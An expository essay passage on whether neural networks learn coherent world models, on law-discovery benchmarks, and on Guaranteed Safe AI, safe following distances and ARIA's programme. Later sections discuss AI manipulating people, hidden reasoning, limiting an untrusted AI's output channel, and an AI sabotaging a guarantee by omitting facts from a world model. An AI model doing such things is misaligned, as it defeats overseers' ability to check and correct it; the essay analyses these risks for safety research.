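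However, the strange map came from the network that handled detours best. That network still produced valid routes for 97% of trips when half of all turns were detours, so an incoherent map can evidently be good enough for most driving.

The table gives little support for the idea that larger networks would do better. The second network had 17 times as many parameters as the first and learned from about ten times as many routes, but its scores were about the same. The third network succeeded, though it was the same size as the second. It had three times as many training routes, but the more likely reason for its success is their variety, since random wandering leads to places and turns that sensible routes avoid.

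Results from Othello support the same reply about training data. The network trained on random games did well on both new tests and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games failed both tests, and it failed immediately when detours were introduced. This comparison is less clean because there were only about 140,000 championship games.

### Orbits without Newton's law

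In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on everything else,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

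Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its force predictions for the remaining points were poor.

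In a larger test, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the network's forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses took the place of the network, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

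A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the orbits may not have contained enough information to determine the force. Two of the study's experiments partly address this concern. In the larger test, the network received two true forces from each test system, which is enough to determine the contribution of the masses. In a further experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the search again returned a nonsensical law.

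The study's general method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalises from a few examples, without looking inside it. For Othello, the researchers assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. If the network organises games by their boards, it should then give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an identical network without that training scored 0.71.

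This result is compatible with Li and colleagues'. The network may represent the board in its activity, and even use that representation to choose moves, without relying on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues also found a likely reason, which is that predicting legal moves doesn't require a network to distinguish between boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the board itself, it often gave a wrong board on which exactly the right moves were legal.

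The earlier training still helped a network learn to tell which player had more discs. Its accuracy was 96% with that training and 75% without it. A network can therefore score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something about the board.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the ten numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other times were mostly poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to apply a theory they already had. The experiment was small and the models are now old.

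### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

The most detailed reply to the orbit study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the network's failure to the way it received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 bins rather than as a number, with no indication that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. The network had to learn the order of the bins from the data and did so only roughly, so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud in its internal representation. Because the network couldn't work out distances, it couldn't work out a force that depends on them.

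In a simplified version of the problem, ten times as much data made the network's internal map about 14 times more accurate, but ten times as many bins made it about 21 times less accurate. Lengthening the network's internal vectors beyond a small size hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues then represented positions as plain numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, which the researchers prevented by adding noise to the positions during training. The network predicted orbits better than any version with bins, but it still had no precise representation of force. Whether it formed one depended on how many past positions it was given.

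Newton's law makes the next position depend on only the last two. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing that pull. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

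With two positions, a simple probe recovered the force almost exactly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, it recovered the ellipse almost exactly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

The networks with longer histories also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose a network by its accuracy would therefore have chosen one that had learned Kepler's theory over one that had learned Newton's. Kepler's theory fits this data because every orbit in it is an ellipse. The two theories make different predictions only in situations that the data leaves out, such as when a third body passes close to the planet.

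Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, though they describe their changes as minimal assumptions. They also used the same value of $GM$ for every orbit, so the network couldn't learn how the force depends on mass. They looked for the force with probes and didn't repeat the original test, in which a network has to generalise from a few known forces. Their work explains much of the 2025 failure but doesn't show that the new network would pass that test.

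Earlier programs have recovered physical laws from data when their designers built in suitable assumptions. One found Newton's law of gravitation from data on orbits after its designers built in his laws of motion. These cases suggest that finding a theory of a small world doesn't always take general intelligence, although people did what was arguably the harder part by supplying the assumptions.

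### Tests of law discovery by experiment

The networks in these studies could only learn from the data they received. Today's language models can plan experiments and write formulas. Zhu notes that their training text also contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences. Asking them to rediscover Newton's law would mostly test their memory, so researchers now ask them to find laws that don't hold in the real world.

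NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, is a widely used test of this kind. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it contains 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, each based on an altered version of a known law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains that the AI system chooses values for the input variables, receives the resulting output, and must state the law after a limited number of queries. In some tasks, the law is part of a larger model, and the AI system knows the model's other equations.

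*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores the answers in two ways. A language model judges whether the proposed formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants, and a separate calculation compares the two formulas' predictions for 5,000 inputs.

A law can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose the true force falls with distance as $1/r^2$ and a system outputs $1/r^{2.1}$. If the two laws agree at a distance of 1, they differ by 7% at a distance of 2, so the wrong law could seem accurate in a small laboratory. At a distance of 1,000, its prediction is about half the true value.

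*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested systems on 118 problems from six disciplines. In one part, systems proposed laws for real scientific data, and a law could fit new data well without being scientifically valid. In the other, they queried a simulator governed by a published equation with new terms added. Systems could recover the published part without finding the new terms, which suggests that they can still rely heavily on familiar formulas. Difficulty choosing the best of several candidate laws also limited their performance.

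Other benchmarks are designed to locate the cause of a failure. *SciGame* (2026) compares systems that must rely on prior knowledge with those that receive fixed observations and those that choose their own experiments, using both real and altered relations. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) keeps the law fixed and changes only how the system may observe it. The data determines the answer in one condition but provably doesn't in the other, where no amount of intelligence would help. A planet's orbit, for example, determines the product $GM$ but not $G$ and $M$ separately.

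NewtonBench tells the system which variables matter, but some newer tests leave more of that for the system to work out. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the system sets up particles in a simulated world, watches how they move, and submits an explanation in words and a program that implements the law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a room with three balls and a grey tile on the floor. In one version, the physics is ordinary and the tile does nothing. Each of the other versions changes one law. A system that reports a strange law in the ordinary room has made a false discovery, which a benchmark with only altered laws could not reveal.

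These are much better tests of step 2, the claim that finding the theory takes general intelligence, than a network's accuracy at predicting orbits. But they use worlds where a short law exists, a simulator can be used to answer every question, and the designers know the right answer. None of these conditions holds for a theory that has to cover prices, illnesses and what a colleague meant by a remark.

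### Reading a learned theory out of a network

An engineer could train a network on the world and use what it has learned as the missing $p$ in a formal specification, because a trained network is a mathematical function that the specification can refer to directly. But a proof based on the taxi network would be about a Manhattan with impossible streets. To find out whether the network's theory is correct, people need it in a form they can examine.

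The methods above all start from a known answer. The street map's reconstruction used the real list of intersections, symbolic regression requires a list of the variables a formula may contain, and a probe for force can only find force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2025 method, which requires a proposed world model to test against. Liu and colleagues make the same point about probes, and add that a network can encode a force without outputting an equation. They suggest using a second network to search the first one's activity for simple relationships nobody had thought to look for.

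*Interpretability* researchers try to understand networks without knowing in advance what they will find. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that their outputs and written reasoning reveal less of their thinking than before. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

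Partial readings of neural networks are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version of a tool that lists the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculation. The list can reveal an intermediate step that the model never wrote down. But it doesn't include the rules that connect the concepts, and a theory needs those rules to imply anything.

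Some researchers are still optimistic about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In Cammarata's view, the many researchers who thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron had misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the network's design. If this holds for language models in general, researchers would have something like a dictionary of a network's parts. They would still have to work out what billions of parts imply together, and the Cyc project suggests that this is hard even when people have written every statement themselves.

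Another approach is to have the AI system write down its theory, as in the law-discovery benchmarks or the programs that language models wrote for Atari games. The written theory might not match what the system uses internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text may leave out more of what it relies on. Such a mismatch is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict the system's behaviour. It matters less for a specification, which needs a theory of the world rather than of the network. People can test a proposed law of gravity against the motions of the planets without knowing how its discoverer arrived at it.

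## Safety guarantees that rest on a model of the world

A proof that a machine will have good effects needs assumptions about the world the machine acts on. Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson divided every software project into the *machine* that engineers build and the *environment*, the part of the real world that the project concerns. The requirements $R$ describe how people want the environment to be. The specification $S$ describes what the machine must do, and the domain assumptions $K$ describe what is true of the environment anyway. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives their scheme as

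$$K, S \vdash R,$$

which means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$ together. The specification alone doesn't secure what people want. Zave describes the lesson of their 1997 paper more strongly: for requirements, the environment isn't the most important thing but "the only thing".

Suppose the requirement is that no car is on a level crossing when a train arrives. A sensor 1,200 metres up the line detects each train, and the specification gives the machine 25 seconds to stop the traffic and lower the barriers. If no train exceeds 40 m/s, every train takes at least 30 seconds to reach the crossing, so the barriers are down in time. Then the railway buys a train that travels at 50 m/s and covers the distance in 24 seconds. The machine still meets its specification, and any proof about its program is still valid, but the requirement fails because $K$ is now false.

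A formal term such as "train detected" also needs a *designation*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following Zave and Jackson, defines this as an informal description of what the term means in the environment. No proof can show that a designation fits the environment. If a maintenance trolley is too light to trigger the sensor, the program correctly derives that the line is clear while the trolley is rolling towards the crossing.

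$K$ is a theory of the world, but it can be very small. For the level crossing, $K$ needs facts about trains, barriers and drivers, but not about prices or illnesses. What a specification requires therefore determines how much of the hardest part it assumes.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* applies a similar scheme to advanced AI. Its 17 authors include David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Omohundro and Nora Ammann. They want an AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

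- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The specification corresponds to $R$ and the world model to $K$. Unlike a definition of ideal behaviour such as AIXI, the specification only has to rule out certain outcomes. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each of the system's proposed plans instead of the system's internal workings.

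The limits of testing motivate this approach. Testers may miss dangerous behaviour in an AI system, and the system may behave differently once it is in use. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Bridge engineers once had a similar problem. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

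Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, it could prove that a chatbot never outputs a certain word. To prove that nobody comes to harm, it needs a model of how the outputs affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
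| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it takes human-made models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with the help of AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
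| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Level 5 covers only properties that don't depend on the world, such as the correctness of a sorting program, even though it sounds like the most ambitious level. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its own machinery and a weaker model of the people around it.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper doubts that anyone can build an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour, and remarks that such a model "itself would constitute an AGI system" (artificial general intelligence). This remark is close to step 1 of the argument about theories of the world, and it comes from supporters of formal guarantees. The paper recommends modelling people by *nondeterminism* instead. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier must show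 that the specification holds for each.

An imperfect model can still support a weaker guarantee. If it is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$ and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. But calculating it requires knowing $\varepsilon$. Engineers can estimate $\varepsilon$ for a bridge from a long record of similar bridges, but no such record exists for a new kind of AI acting in situations it has helped to create.

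### Whether a good enough model is possible

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs concern systems of symbols and can't guarantee how a machine will behave in the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the program, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect verification of it would leave the other four fifths. He expects the gap between what is proved and what happens to be far larger for the threats that worry AI researchers most, because these involve human bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely or measure completely.

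Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, is also sceptical. He complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that it is needed. The two arguments often come from different people, but success with an electrical grid still doesn't show that the method works for a system that talks to millions of people.

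Ammann replied in 2025 that the critics demand more precision than a guarantee needs. Her model of a machine might imply only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. This leaves the exact temperature open, but it can be true, and it is enough to prove that nothing melts at 60. What she wants is a *sound over-approximation*, a model that may allow more outcomes than can really occur but never leaves out one that can. If $F(s,a)$ is the set of states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$, and $G(s,a)$ the set that the model allows, the condition is

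$$F(s,a) \subseteq G(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

When every state in $G(s,a)$ is safe, so is every state in $F(s,a)$, whichever one occurs.

A delivery robot on a pavement could use a sound model of pedestrians with a single assumption, that anyone on foot may move in any direction at up to 13 m/s. The fastest sprinters reach about 12.5 m/s, so the model covers every pedestrian without a theory of where people want to go. But it allows a pedestrian to be anywhere within 130 metres of their starting point after ten seconds, so a robot that had to prove it would touch nobody in that time could hardly ever operate. Lowering the limit to 2 m/s would shrink the radius to 20 metres, but the model would no longer be sound, because a running child can exceed that speed.

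Proving less at a time eases this problem. In a design that Ammann describes, a capable but untrusted controller operates the machine, and a simple backup controller can always bring it to safety from certain states. The verifier checks only that the machine will still be in one of those states two steps from now. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. For the robot, the backup only has to stop it. If stopping takes half a second, the verifier only has to consider people within a few metres. The method needs a safe state to return to, so it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as injecting a drug.

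The argument that a theory of the world is AI-hard doesn't apply to sound over-approximations. It depends on using the theory to do other things, such as passing a Turing test by deriving what a person would say. The pedestrian model doesn't predict where anyone will walk or what they will say, so the reduction doesn't work for it, even if the model is correct in everything it rules out.

A sound model must also rule out enough to be useful. A model in which anything can happen is sound for every possible world but proves nothing. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it absurd to claim that people can build models for the important cases that are both sound and useful. Ammann thinks they can in some cases, such as supply chains and power grids, but not all of her evidence concerns soundness. For example, she cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. Its designers approximated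 the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat many people. She acknowledges that this approximation has no proved limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that rough models can be useful, which few critics would deny.

Soundness is a strong claim about the world, because one missing outcome is enough to make the guarantee false. Models taken from capable AI systems aren't automatically sound, since an agent can do well on most tasks without knowing that a rare event is possible. Ammann adds a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs and switches the system to a cautious mode when they disagree. This helps if the first observation that contradicts the model is harmless, but it comes too late if that observation is the accident itself.

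*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a dangerous AI could know enough to make one plan work without anyone knowing enough to rule out every harmful plan, which a guarantee requires. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read. The paper argues more convincingly that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

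### Known physics and the meaning of harm

Omohundro agrees with many of Dickson's specific points but rejects his claim that science lacks complete rules for the physical world. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. The theory has gaps, such as black holes and the early universe, and nobody has fully tested it above about $10^{11}$ electron volts. But a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts, so these gaps shouldn't matter to a machine on Earth.

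Even if Carroll is right, the laws are of little use until someone can derive things from them. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Other critics add that engineers use a different approximation for each material and purpose, which they check by experiment and rarely derive from fundamental physics.

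Omohundro answers that one can often prove things about a system without simulating it. Take a weight that slides without friction on a spring of stiffness $k$. Its total energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, where $m$ is its mass, $v$ its speed and $x$ its distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. If $E$ is 1 joule and $k$ is 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres forever, and nobody has to calculate where it is at any moment. Omohundro wants engineers to design systems so that such proofs exist. This is good advice for machines. Nobody designed people that way, and no known conserved quantity limits what a person will do next.

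The larger difficulty is defining harm, which would remain even if computers were fast enough to simulate everything. Suppose a computer could list the position of every particle in a room after each action a machine might take. Two of the futures contain a person with the same cut in the abdomen, one made by a surgeon with the patient's consent and the other by an attacker. Telling which is harm requires a rule that picks out the people among the particles and states what leaves them worse off. The laws of physics don't contain such a rule. In Zave and Jackson's terms, "harm" needs a designation, and a complete theory of $K$'s physical part doesn't supply one.

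*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that harm is hard to formalise and that people disagree about borderline cases. A *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies harm, is easier to specify, but a system may reduce the proxy without reducing the harm. For example, if the specification limited emergency hospital admissions, a system could satisfy it by making ambulances harder to call. The paper's scale of safety specifications ends with one that encodes everything humans might want in every context, which would require a theory of people as well as of physics.

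Omohundro's practical proposals mostly avoid having to define harm. For a machine that makes DNA, he suggests that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that engineers prove the machine can't make any others. Checking a sequence against the list doesn't require a theory of disease. The board still has to judge what is harmless, and engineers have to protect the machine from tampering. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof.

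Ammann describes a more flexible test for viruses. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so one could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of those cells and reject the virus if any combination might let it in. She admits that the test is beyond current abilities and would reject some useful gene therapies. It is a good example of a sound over-approximation because it doesn't require simulating a body. But it is sound only for human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass and still cause a famine.

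### The safe following distance

Road traffic also involves people, but one useful rule for it needs very little theory. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who work at the driving technology company Mobileye, wanted an alternative to using miles driven as evidence of safety. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presents a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

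People have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A self-driving car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, without a fatal accident. Driving that far without one therefore doesn't show that the car is safer than a person. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a rate a thousand times lower. Testing for that rate would take on the order of 30 billion miles and would have to start again after every change to the driving software.

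The difficulty remains with simulation. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one driving program correctly and fail for the next, because the new program occasionally does something odd and the simulator doesn't model how this confuses human drivers. The same applies to any learned world model tested only on the behaviour of earlier systems.

Their first rule is not to hit someone from behind. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and at worst accelerates at $a$ until then. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If the speeds are $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front car, the smallest safe gap is

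$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers $20 + 1.5 = 21.5$ metres while responding and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs $23^2/8 \approx 66.1$ metres to stop, for a total of 87.6. The front car stops in $20^2/16 = 25$ metres, so the gap must be at least 62.6 metres.

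Because the front car brakes harder, once it is the slower of the two it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. It is therefore enough to compare the points where they stop. From this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car can follow the rule forever. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car responds within the time $\rho$ and then brakes until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. No collision can occur while it responds and brakes, and none can occur at other times, because the gap is then safe.

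The formula above follows from the equations of motion, but the original derivation contained a small error, which an engineer at another company found and Braun (2018) corrects in *Minimum safe distance*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a more thorough check, in which researchers stated the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that cars following it don't collide with the car ahead. They also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so they could compare it with simulated traffic.

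The rule needs no theory of why people brake, because the proof allows any braking by the front driver up to the limit. The driver may have seen a dog, dropped a phone or had no reason at all. Guaranteed Safe AI recommends this nondeterminism for modelling people, and it works here because tyres and brakes restrict what a driver can make the car do.

The proof depends on the numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that kept exactly the required gap hits it at about 6 m/s. If the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost at once, the gap should have been nearly 88 metres. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the gap should have been about 85 metres. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the speeds and the gap correctly and that neither car reverses.

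If the rules assumed that the front car could stop instantly, every car would have to treat the one ahead as a stationary obstacle, and traffic wouldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits. They present their rules as an interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. Choosing $b_{\max}$ is then partly a decision about which risks a driver has to guard against. The chosen value is not strictly sound as a physical limit, since some cars can brake harder than the law would assume.

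The guarantee that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to prove is also limited to their car never causing an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't ensure that the cars around it won't hit it, and a rule that forbade such situations would stop it from driving. Further rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. If everyone followed all the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

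### A specification against manipulation

Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems so capable that talking to them may no longer be safe, because they could understand and exploit human psychology. Critics asked her how anyone would write a specification against this, or a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

If we model the listener as in the example of the cars, allowing any physically possible response, then any message could lead to a terrible action and the verifier would have to reject every message. The verifier can approve harmless messages only if the model rules out some responses. Engineers can measure the limit of a car's brakes, but nobody knows a similar limit on how much a sentence can change what someone does. That limit would depend on who reads the sentence, what they already believe and what they heard the day before.

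The specification is no easier to get right, because it has to distinguish manipulation from good advice, and both can change a person's mind using only true statements. It could require that the listener would approve of the influence after learning how it worked. Checking this means predicting what a particular person would think in a situation that may never arise. A verifier that could do this for everyone would need the accurate model of human behaviour that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself equates with general intelligence.

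Ammann largely concedes the point. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open. Nor does she think it suits problems that depend on what individual people do. It could suit problems where individual differences average out, such as the total demand for electricity in a city. For systems that might manipulate people, she would restrict what reaches those people. If the AI must solve a formally stated problem, and prove both that its solution is correct and that no other exists, its only remaining choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. If there are 1,000 acceptable solutions, its choice among them can convey about 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A few such answers might be enough for a short message to an accomplice, but not for a persuasive essay.

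The main attraction of this guarantee is that it needs no psychology. But it excludes most of what people use AI for, because few requests have a single correct answer, and even fewer have one that anybody can prove is unique. The limit on information also doesn't make the answer safe, so if the problem is to design a chemical plant, the plant needs its own specification.

### What exists in late 2026

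Dalrymple set out to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its Safeguarded AI programme runs from 2024 to 2027 and has a budget of £59 million. The original aim was to build a *gatekeeper*, a system that would let a powerful AI act in safety-critical settings only when its actions came with a mathematical guarantee. A successful gatekeeper was supposed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

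The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to spend £18 million on a team that would train AI systems to do the modelling and proving. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of these skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems, and Ammann took over as director, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI before companies made the riskiest systems openly available, but concluded that this hope had failed. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

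The programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking formal models, and on computer security. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, which all aim to develop a language in which people and AI systems can soundly over-approximate many kinds of environment. Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory was one of the closed projects. In an earlier applied project, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

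The security projects are meant to produce software whose most important properties have machine-checked proofs. AI is meant to do much of the work, and a separate team is meant to try to break the results. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a budget of £20 million for three to six teams. By November 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it had chosen.

Security is a sensible place to start, because much of the environment is software and hardware that people designed. Ammann recalls that in an earlier American programme, verified components withstood expert attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying the components was very laborious, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software.

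AI systems are now reducing that effort. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that Harmonic's AI agent, Aristotle, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is writing a formal description of an instruction language for NVIDIA's chips so that it can prove programs for them are correct. That description is a small world model, which the company can compare with NVIDIA's documentation.

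Protecting a program from its surroundings is easier than preventing it from harming them. Proving that nobody can make a server leak its keys mostly requires a description of the server and of what an attacker can send it. Proving that an AI agent with internet access will never damage anyone else's server would require a description of every server it might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

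AI systems write proofs about software, and they write models when they have a manual to follow or a small world to observe, as with the programs that predicted Atari games. None of these results comes close to an audited model of a hospital or a city. ARIA lists medical devices, clinical trials and energy grids as later applications, and its decision to start with software suggests that this is where people can obtain $K$ today.

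### Whether AI can build the model that keeps AI safe

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI count on AI to write most of the models, since writing them by hand would take far too long. This looks circular if only very advanced AI can write the world model, because the model would then come after the systems it was supposed to make safe, and people would have to trust one such system to control another.

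Dickson argues that experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and formal methods without producing the required models, so he doubts that AI at the level of human experts would change much. He thinks the models would require superintelligence and would therefore come too late. He underrates what a very large increase in expert labour can do. Proving theorems about software also took experts years of work, and it is becoming much easier without superintelligence. But his argument still has some force for models, where progress may depend on experiments and measurements as much as on thinking.

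People can rely on a proof from an untrusted AI, however the AI found it, because a small, well-understood program can check each step. The program rejects the proof if any step is invalid, whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

No such program can check whether a world model is true. Suppose an AI writes a model of a power grid with 5,000 components and leaves out the fact that two of the lines hang from the same pylon. A proof that the grid survives the loss of any one line would still be valid relative to the model, but a storm that brings down the pylon would cut both lines. Past records won't reveal the omission if that pylon has never fallen. A human reviewer would have to notice that one fact is missing from a model of 5,000 components. Engineers found the mistake in the derivation of the following distance, but that derivation is only half a page long.

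An AI working to undermine the guarantee could choose what to leave out of the model. Ammann therefore opposes fully automating the work. She wants narrow AI systems to help experts write models that people can read, and to search for surprising consequences of those models. In her 2026 plan, she observes that as AI takes over the proofs, people mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so they must audit these carefully. She still lists how much AI can help the programme as an open question, because the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are.

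People can sometimes avoid this circularity by using a weaker system, which they have good reason to trust, to help model the environment of a stronger one. This works as long as writing the model takes less ability than the stronger system has. That is probably true for a power grid, because the facts are in engineering records and anyone can inspect the pylons. It probably isn't true for manipulation, because an AI that could accurately predict how each person would respond to each message would have the ability that the specification was supposed to guard against.
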